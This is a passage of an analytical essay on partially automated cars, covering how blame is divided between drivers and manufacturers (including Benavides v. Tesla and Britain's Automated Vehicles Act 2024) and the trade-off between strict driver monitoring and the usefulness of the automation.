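The first driver made no such choice. She could not decide to notice that her mind had wandered, so anyone who wants to blame her has to point to an earlier decision, most obviously switching on the automation. She is to blame for that only if it was unreasonably risky and she could have known it. She used a legal product as its maker intended, and nobody has shown that she would have been safer driving by hand. Many other drivers' minds wandered that evening without consequence, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's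 objection to punishing bad luck applies to her quite well.

A driver can still be to blame for switching on the automation if they have good reason to expect to supervise it badly, for example because they are already exhausted, have ignored several warnings that day, or are on a road that the manual rules out. But the manufacturer had already decided to sell the system, and it knew far more about how drivers behave than any one customer could.

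A driver who was texting can claim to have been daydreaming, and courts may struggle to tell the difference. Phone records and the car's camera can often show what the driver was doing.

### The moral crumple zone

Even a driver who deserves some blame can receive too much of it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failed machine absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

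Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators had inferred it from a misleading tank reading. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she objects that focusing on those actions hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

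She sees the same pattern in the Uber crash in Tempe. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever that software was driving. The safety driver, who according to the police had been streaming television, was also at fault, but the early coverage concentrated on her fault rather than Uber's.

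Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s. By the time the press reported those accidents, months of inquiry had traced them to software, and the technicians escaped blame.

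### Whether excused drivers would still watch

Excusing drivers could weaken their reason to pay attention. If complacency were a defence, the drivers who trusted their cars most would have the best excuse, and a driver who expected to escape blame might be more likely to use a phone at the wheel.

This is a good reason not to excuse deliberate distraction, but a much weaker reason to punish unintended lapses, which penalties do little to prevent. Excusing only unintended lapses would barely weaken deterrence, as long as courts could recognise a false claim of daydreaming.

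Manufacturers respond to incentives too. Suppose better monitoring costs $100 per car and reduces the chance that the car will have a crash that does $10 million of harm during its lifetime from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The expected harm falls from $500 to $300 per car, so the monitoring is worth twice its price. If drivers bear all the liability, the manufacturer saves nothing by installing it. If the manufacturer always pays a third of the harm, it saves about $67, still less than the $100 cost.

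Under product-liability law, by contrast, the manufacturer pays only if the car was defective. If courts consider the car defective without the monitoring but not with it, installing it saves the manufacturer a third of the whole $500, or about $167. A company that bears only part of the blame can therefore have enough reason to install monitoring, provided it can predict what courts will accept.

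### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

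McGee could have prevented the crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at his speed. He knew that he was responsible for stopping, and about a minute before the crash the car had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound a warning or brake.

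The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it. Tesla's manual reserved the steering feature for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. He had also received 23 strikeouts from the monitoring system in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. At the time, a driver could clear a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive, and McGee often did. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

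One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the week-long suspensions Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash. That is plausible for a driver with this record, but a suspension would have had to be in force on the day of the crash or have changed his habits before then. The experts also conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

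Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused because an injury can have several legal causes and evidence suggested that Tesla's design was one of them. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

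The jury blamed McGee more than Tesla, but it had six years' worth of evidence about both, so he did not become a moral crumple zone in this trial. The verdict may affect manufacturers less than its size suggests. Marquette Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that in most states a driver found 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. In an earlier trial, a jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Manufacturers therefore face the greatest legal risk from crashes that hurt bystanders.

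### The appeal

In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator. It warned that such verdicts would lead manufacturers to drop safety features for fear of being punished when drivers misuse them. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Business groups supported Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's amicus brief in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury faulted Tesla for lacking three technologies that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, camera-based driver monitoring, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The objection is strongest for automatic braking, which might also have caused false stops. It is weaker for the other two, because General Motors had been selling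 Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways since 2017. Tesla could also have lengthened the lockout without new technology.

The groups worry more broadly that manufacturers that add one safety feature become liable for omitting others. If juries would blame a company whatever it installed, the saving in the earlier example would fall from $167 back to $67, and the company would leave the monitoring out. Punitive damages can make up for cases in which a company escapes paying, but if juries award them too freely, companies may drop useful features. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court the opposite, that liability encourages companies to build safer products. Either prediction could come true, depending on how clearly courts explain what would have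 made the car acceptable.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the judgment (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

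### Settling the division in advance

A jury divides the blame years after a crash, when neither side can change what it did. Legislators could instead settle the division beforehand. In their JURIST commentary on conditional automation, Widen and Koopman ask them to clarify three points:

- Whether the user is criminally liable while the system is driving. A manufacturer's statement that the user may read a book doesn't bind a court.
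- When liability returns to the user after a takeover request, and what happens if the car hands over in a situation that nobody could rescue.
- Whether the manufacturer is criminally liable when the user isn't, for example if the car runs a red light and kills someone.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but isn't controlling it. While the authorised feature is engaged, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives.

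The protection ends if the car has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. A user who takes over remains protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier, provided they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. This covers users who are handed a situation they cannot rescue. But to rely on the protection, users have to prove that they were in charge at the time and that the takeover period had not ended, so they may need the car's records.

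The Act's protection covers how the car drives, but not the user's own conduct. A drunk user-in-charge can still be guilty of drink-driving, and someone who tampers with the car to engage the feature where it isn't authorised is not protected. These exceptions fit Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's principle because they concern things the user can control. The takeover rule fits it only if the time allowed is long enough, and some participants in the Department for Transport's simulator study needed more than ten seconds.

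Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how the car drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, as the *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* sets out.

Each way of dividing responsibility gives drivers and manufacturers different incentives.

| Who bears the responsibility | Driver's reason to watch | Manufacturer's reason to improve the car |
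|---|---|---|
| The driver alone | Strong against texting, weak against mind-wandering | Weak, apart from recalls and reputation |
| Driver and manufacturer, by share of fault | Much the same, since the driver still faces blame | Strong if courts make clear what counts as a defect |
| All users, through insurance | Weak, unless careless drivers pay more | Weak, unless owners of worse models pay more |
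| The manufacturer, while an authorised system drives | None needed until the car asks the user to take over | Strong |

The British protection covers only authorised cars, which must pass a "self-driving test" by being able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. A driver who must supervise a partially automated car therefore stays responsible for everything it does, however capable it is. This gives a manufacturer some reason to keep a very capable car at Level 2 instead of seeking authorisation and taking responsibility for its mistakes. The manufacturer would lose customers who want to read or watch films while travelling, but avoid a large liability.

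New British regulations will limit one advantage of that strategy. From 7 January 2027, they will restrict the terms companies can use to market driver assistance, so that buyers don't mistake it for self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In the Florida case against Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" led drivers to expect too much of the car.

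## What strict enforcement costs in usefulness

People who pay for a car that steers itself may hope to answer messages, sleep on the way home or arrive less tired. Strict monitoring stops them from messaging and sleeping, and if it irritates them enough, they may arrive just as tired. Critics therefore object that strict enforcement leaves a partly automated car no better than a manual one.

### A car that drives but frees no time

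If the driver has to watch the road as closely as when driving by hand, the automation frees none of their time. People who can't drive, such as children, blind people and drunk adults, still can't travel alone in the car, because they can't supervise it either. Supervising may even be worse than driving, because steering at least gives people something to do.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin raised most of this objection in 2014. They wrote that a duty to intervene would deprive autonomous cars of "much of their utility", because owners couldn't nap on the way, ride home drunk, send their children to school or leave the car to find its own parking space. Physically impaired, disabled and elderly people couldn't use such cars at all. But they did not think the lost convenience was of immediate ethical relevance, and they accepted the duty for as long as it prevented crashes.

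A year earlier, in Driverless Future's *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot*, the technology analyst Alexander Hars had argued against requiring supervision. He said that people can't supervise a car that drives for many miles without incident, and that they don't need to, because a capable car must be able to recognise situations it can't handle and hand over control. He argued that requiring supervision would therefore delay driverless cars, lead to more deaths, and keep elderly and disabled people without a licence waiting for transport, but he did not argue that supervision frees no time.

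Research on vigilance largely supports Hars's view of human supervisors, but he was too optimistic about the cars. A car can reach its limits without warning the driver, as Ford's cruise control did when it failed to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed. Hars also doubted that driver assistance could gradually evolve into driverless cars. If heavy rain starts suddenly, a car that needs time to hand over control must keep driving safely until the driver is ready, and a car that can do that can probably drive a long way in heavy rain. Carmakers have avoided this problem by making the driver responsible at every moment, which is why they need the driver's constant attention.

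Relaxing the monitoring would not help people who can't drive. A blind person can't supervise the car whether its camera is on or off, so the objection that such people are excluded applies to partial automation itself. Lax monitoring does give people who can drive time to read messages, at some risk to themselves and others.

Even strict rules leave drivers some freedom to look around. Under Euro NCAP's limit for accumulated short glances, a driver could look away for almost 10 seconds in every 30, or nearly 20 minutes in an hour. But no single look could last more than three or four seconds, so the driver could change the music but not write an email.

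### What drivers get from a car they have to watch

The IIHS regards partial automation as a convenience feature that makes long drives easier. Drivers whose eyes are strictly monitored can still rest a leg in stop-and-go traffic and avoid hours of small steering corrections. A rule that requires hands on the wheel takes away some of the relief from steering.

It is less clear how much this reduces fatigue. Drivers report a lower workload after automated driving, but in the Stuttgart test-track study, supervising for 17 minutes was about as demanding as driving by hand. Some of the relief may come from paying less attention, and strict monitoring would remove that part. To find out, researchers could lend people the same car with strict and lax monitoring and compare how tired they were after several hours of driving.

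In a US survey by Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017), the average household was willing to pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation, though many households would pay nothing for either. Respondents chose between hypothetical cars, which they may have imagined very differently from the products now on sale.

Tesla's customers already pay for a system that they must supervise, which is evidence that they still find it useful. The system, FSD, costs American drivers $99 a month, according to InsideHook's *Tesla Is Effectively Ending its Autopilot Feature* (2026), or about $4 an hour for somebody who uses it for 300 hours a year. However, some subscribers may only want lane centring, which Tesla stopped including with new Model 3 and Model Y cars in early 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, evidently agrees with the critics that supervision takes away much of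 the value, since he has said that the "massive value jump" will come when people can use their phones or sleep for the whole ride.

TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who have made Full Self-Driving (FSD) their normal way of driving. Their habits are strong evidence that an automated car can be useful even if somebody has to supervise it, but weaker evidence that it would be useful under strict supervision. If these owners like FSD partly because it lets them look at their phones, they would value a stricter version less.

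Better sensors can make monitoring both stricter and more convenient. In 2024, Tesla switched FSD's main attention check in the United States from steering torque to the cabin camera and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The change makes FSD somewhat more comfortable for attentive drivers and makes it easier to catch drivers who look down.

### Little sign of fewer crashes

Partial automation would be worth having even without free time if it prevented crashes, which it might do by keeping a steady distance from the car in front and holding the middle of the lane. But most cars that have it also have automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it starts to leave its lane. These features act only when something is going wrong, and drivers can benefit from them without handing over the driving.

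The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched equipment records for about 12 million General Motors vehicles with more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states. Automatic emergency braking led to 57 percent fewer injury crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead. Lane-keeping assistance led to 14 percent fewer injury crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

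Partial automation adds a safety benefit only if it prevents crashes that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking do not. The IIHS (2024) summarises insurance studies of Nissan and BMW cars. Among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, those with the warning and braking systems had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, made no further difference. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer such claims, compared with 13 percent for those with only the warning and braking systems, but adding lane centring made no significant difference.

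The apparent benefit of BMW's adaptive cruise control may have come from better emergency braking. Cicchino (2024) explains in *Convenience or safety system?* that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had emergency braking that used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the IIHS, looked for benefits that might not show up in the insurance data. She used police reports from 17 states to examine the kinds of crash that partial automation could prevent, on the motorways where people mostly use it. The Nissan results initially seemed to show a benefit. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 percent fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer.

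Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system because its lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle. The apparent benefit was just as large on these roads, so something other than the automation had probably caused it. Better headlights were one possible cause, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, she could examine only lane departures, and partial automation had no significant effect on them.

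A much larger study also suggests that a big benefit is unlikely. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, used equipment data on 98 million vehicles. The table shows how much less often cars with each combination of features left the road in single-vehicle crashes than cars with none of them. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

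| Severity | Lane departure warning and lane keeping | The same plus lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 5% (3 to 7) | 4% (1 to 7) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 9% (5 to 13) | 11% (5 to 16) |
| Fatal or serious injury | No significant reduction | 12% (1 to 21) |

Lane centring seems to reduce the worst crashes, but the range is so wide that the true reduction could be close to zero. In the other two rows, the ranges for the two kinds of car overlap almost completely.

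None of these studies could establish whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, so a real benefit could be too diluted to detect. For example, if a fifth of these crashes would have happened with lane centring on, and it prevented half of that fifth, the total would fall by only 10 percent. The cars Cicchino studied are also old by now, and newer systems may do better.

Manufacturers know when their automation is on, but their crash figures can still mislead if drivers use it mostly on safer roads. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10 percent of the crashes, so a mile on an interstate produced about a third as many crashes as a mile elsewhere. A system used only on interstates would look three times as safe as driving on other roads even if it had no effect. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's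 published figures for the amount of motorway driving, crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash statistics that Tesla publishes for FSD, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

Strict enforcement is easier to defend because the automation has no visible safety benefit. A driver who finds the monitoring unbearable, turns the automation off and drives attentively loses some comfort but, as far as anybody can tell, little or no safety, and emergency braking still works. This argument does not apply to a driver who turns the automation off in order to text.

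### Switching off to read a message

Musk has argued that strict monitoring does this. On a call with investors in January 2025, he said people were turning off the automation to check their messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them", and steering with their knees while they read. He called this "significantly less safe" than leaving the automation on. Gerut (2025), in *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced*, reports the remarks, which included no figures.

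In November 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and expected to allow texting within a month or two. On 4 December, a Tesla owner asked whether the latest version of FSD let him text while the car was driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every state, and Tesla's own Model Y manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot on. Electrek pointed out that the cabin camera still triggered a warning when drivers looked down for too long, and that they could still receive a strike.

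Tesla has since relaxed its reminders for American drivers, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which summarises a report by Electrek. In Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority has approved a stricter Tesla update, and ten other countries have recognised the approval. The update warns drivers earlier, counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation, and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h where such speeds are legal. Tesla can evidently sell the same system with different levels of strictness. Comparing crashes and usage in the two markets could be informative, although the roads and drivers also differ.

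Musk's claim is plausible, because drivers can avoid a strike by taking over before they read a message. But people also text in cars with no automation, and some of the drivers Musk described would have texted while driving anyway. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many do it because of the monitoring.

Tesla could test whether strict monitoring leads drivers to turn off FSD so they can use their phones. Its cars record when drivers turn FSD off, and the cabin camera could detect whether they look down or pick up a phone in the next few seconds. Tesla could send stricter software over the air to a random half of its cars and compare the two groups. If strict monitoring causes the behaviour, more of the drivers with the stricter version should turn off FSD and immediately reach for a phone.

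Musk also compares texting while the automation is on only to texting while steering by hand, and not to the safest option, which is not texting. Drivers will probably text more if a carmaker permits it. Alexandra Mueller of the IIHS told Rogelberg that existing safety assessments would no longer apply if drivers could text, because the technology works by supporting a person who is still involved in driving.

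Monitoring drivers just as closely when they steer by hand would also remove the incentive to switch off the automation, without relaxing the rules for automated driving. In Europe, new cars have to warn distracted drivers whether or not the automation is on, so taking over silences the warning only briefly unless the driver has also turned off the warnings for manual driving.

### How much switching off would cancel the benefit

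A simple model shows how many people would have to behave as Musk describes for strict monitoring to do more harm than good. Suppose that an attentive person driving by hand has a crash risk of 1.0 per mile. The other risks are invented too:

- 0.9 for attentive supervision of the automation
- 1.2 for lax supervision
- 2.0 for driving by hand while distracted

With lax monitoring, everybody supervises poorly and the average risk is 1.2. With strict monitoring, a share *q* of drivers switch off the automation and drive distracted, while the rest supervise attentively. If they all drive the same distance, strict monitoring lowers the average risk only if

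0.9(1 − *q*) + 2.0*q* < 1.2

The left side simplifies to 0.9 + 1.1*q*, so *q* must be less than 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 27 percent.

More precisely, *q* is a share of the miles driven. If every driver switched the automation off only while texting, and texted for 5 percent of each journey, *q* would be 5 percent and the average risk about 0.96, well below 1.2. Strict monitoring would backfire only if it led drivers to spend more than a quarter of their miles driving manually while distracted.

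The threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers, as the table shows by changing one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Strict monitoring is safer if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 27% |
| Attentive supervision is no safer than attentive manual driving (1.0) | 20% |
| Lax supervision is as safe as attentive manual driving (1.0) | 9% |
| Distracted manual driving is much more dangerous (5.0) | 7% |
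| Warnings during manual driving make distraction less dangerous (1.5) | 50% |

Given the crash studies, the second row may be closest to the truth. The third row describes a car so capable that it hardly needs supervision, and Musk's argument is much stronger in that case. Texting by hand may also be more dangerous than assumed in the original figures, particularly if the driver is steering with their knees. With a threshold of 7 percent, a modest amount of switching off would cancel the benefit.

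The last row shows why monitoring should continue when the driver takes over. In this example, making distracted manual driving a quarter less dangerous nearly doubles how much drivers can switch off the automation before strict enforcement stops improving safety.

Drivers who switch the feature off and then drive attentively change the result very little. If half of drivers did so, at a risk of 1.0, the original threshold would fall from 27 to about 23 percent. Strict monitoring would still be safer, but half of drivers would have stopped using a feature they had paid for.

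### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

American drivers once rejected an effective safety device. Under federal rules, most new cars from model year 1974 had an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Carmakers could have installed automatic protection such as airbags instead, but almost none did.

Observers found about twice as many drivers wearing belts in cars with the interlock as in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But many people hated it. The sensors could register a bag of groceries on the passenger seat as an unbelted person, which kept the car from starting. Some drivers disconnected the system or left the belt permanently buckled behind them.

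In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress prohibited the government from requiring interlocks. It also limited any required belt buzzer to eight seconds, a restriction that lasted until 2012. The backlash against interlocks therefore also kept the government from requiring a longer buzzer, which was a milder measure.

Regulators have reason to fear something similar if they require strict lockouts, especially if the cameras often misread attentive drivers. But a locked-out driver can still drive by hand, whereas one who triggered the interlock couldn't go anywhere. Lockouts also affect only people who use the automation, while the interlock affected everyone who bought a new car, including careful people with shopping on the seat. Most people who use the automation would never see a lockout if it worked accurately.

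Americans eventually started wearing seat belts after states began requiring them in 1984. Police enforced the laws, and about nine in ten front-seat occupants now wear a belt. Governments could enforce belt use without relying on the car because an officer can see a missing belt from outside. They can't do the same for a driver who keeps glancing at a screen, so they have more reason to make automatic enforcement tolerable.

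### More help in return for more attention

Euro NCAP tries to stop manufacturers from selling more assistance than their monitoring can support. Its assisted driving grading, which is separate from the star rating, scores each car out of 100 for the help it provides and out of 100 for keeping the driver engaged, then counts only the lower score. The car can earn up to 100 more points for safety backup, which covers how it responds to failures, emergencies and sleeping or unresponsive drivers.

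Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for backup. Its total is 60 + 80 = 140, which is graded "good". Improving the steering to raise assistance to 100 would not change the total. Raising engagement to 80 would increase the total to 160 and the grade to "very good".

The rule encourages manufacturers to improve monitoring as they add assistance, which helps because drivers supervise a more capable car less closely. But only 25 of the 100 engagement points are for monitoring the driver. Another 25 are for the information customers receive, including whether the system's name contains a word like "assist" and avoids "auto" and "pilot". The other 50 are for how clearly the car displays what the automation is doing and how well it lets the driver steer alongside it. A car could earn a high engagement score with mediocre monitoring.

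Unlike the star rating, this grading rewards lockouts. A manufacturer can earn 4 points if the car disables the automation for the rest of the journey after about three visual distractions within half an hour. Points for detecting distraction are capped at 20, so a car that already scores 20 gains nothing from a lockout. Euro NCAP therefore encourages lockouts but does not require them, which may be wise after the experience with seat belts.

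Manufacturers are also allowed to relax their warnings when conditions seem undemanding. A car that normally warns drivers after they look away for three seconds may wait up to 4.5 seconds, as long as its timing depends on the situation, such as whether there are pedestrians or the vehicle ahead is close. In at least one kind of demanding situation, it must be as strict as during manual driving.

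This resembles Musk's idea of allowing phone use "depending on context", but the limit is far too short for writing a message. Relaxing warnings on quiet roads is still risky. The San Antonio crash happened on a straight, lit and nearly empty motorway. At 70 mph, a car travels another 47 metres in the extra second and a half that the driver looks away.

Euro NCAP can withhold points for monitoring that drivers reject, or withdraw them later. This discourages manufacturers from passing the laboratory tests with a system that owners will hate and turn off.

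The threat works best against false alarms, which a test driver can easily notice. It should not apply to accurate warnings that people dislike because they would rather look at their phones. An attentive professional on a short drive also can't tell how an ordinary owner will feel about the warnings after six months of commuting. To judge that, Euro NCAP would need records of how often owners switch off the monitoring or the automation.

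### Limiting where the automation works

Some manufacturers restrict automation to roads it can handle well. General Motors, for example, limits Super Cruise to roads the company has mapped. Koopman argues that every car should enforce such limits itself by refusing to switch the automation on, or handing back control in an orderly way, when the road or weather is unsuitable. He notes that many severe crashes have happened because drivers used automation outside the conditions it was designed for.

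A driver can't always judge those conditions, because lane markings wear away and haze thickens into fog gradually. Koopman also argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because a driver who knows the car won't stop will watch for the lights. Automation that attempts less can therefore be easier to supervise.

Such limits would have prevented George McGee from using Autopilot on the country road where he hit the parked Tahoe. They also annoy attentive drivers less than frequent warnings do, because they block the automation only in certain places and the car can display the reason. Speed limits on the automation work the same way. To earn the IIHS's top rating, a partial automation system must be unavailable above 80 mph or when automatic emergency braking is switched off.

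Somebody who buys partial automation for long motorway journeys loses little if it works only on motorways, but for the owners who use FSD on 95 percent of their trips, driving in towns is a large part of what they pay for. Even with this restriction, the car would have to monitor drivers, because their attention fades most on monotonous motorway journeys.

### Cars that need no supervisor

The surest way to give drivers their time back is to build a car they don't have to supervise. Conditional automation makes this possible in some circumstances, but few people have bought it. Honda leased 100 cars with it in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, reportedly because it was expensive and few customers wanted it, and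 concentrated on supervised systems instead. General Motors plans to launch a system in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road on motorways.

These systems offered drivers very little free time, so their weak sales don't show that people have no use for it. They worked only on certain motorways, and mostly in slow traffic. Even after a 2025 improvement, Drive Pilot worked only up to 95 km/h in Germany. On a 40-minute commute with 10 minutes of congestion, a system that works only in traffic jams frees at most 10 minutes. Its user must also stay awake, sober and able to take over, so it doesn't help people who can't drive.

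Driverless taxis provide most of the benefits that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin thought supervision would take away. A passenger in a Waymo, which has Level 4 automation, can sleep, read or ride home drunk, and doesn't need a licence. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) estimate in *Rise of the machines* that driverless Waymos had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often.

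Waymo's driverless cars had injury crashes 81 percent less often than human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Human drivers don't report every collision, so Teoh and colleagues had to read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Different judgements would change the exact percentages, but hardly enough to eliminate a difference this large.

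Waymo's own published analyses also report far fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The similar finding by Teoh and colleagues is reassuring because the IIHS, which published their study, does not sell taxi rides.

A rule that drivers must watch a partly automated car doesn't stop a company from seeking permission to run a driverless one, so it need not hold up driverless cars as Hars feared. Waymo developed its service while carmakers were selling supervised systems to the public. The rule may slow Tesla, though, because Tesla improves its software with data from its customers' journeys. In January 2026, Musk estimated that Tesla would need about 10 billion miles of such data for safe unsupervised driving, and the company had a little over 7 billion, according to InsideHook. If strict monitoring led customers to use FSD less, the data would accumulate more slowly. But on those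 same journeys, the public depends on Tesla's customers to catch the software's mistakes.

For now, driverless taxis can't replace a supervised car on a long journey. They serve only certain cities, and in November 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway rides throughout the United States after several of its cars entered a construction closure in California. Someone driving 300 miles to visit relatives has to watch the road, whether they steer by hand or supervise a car that steers.
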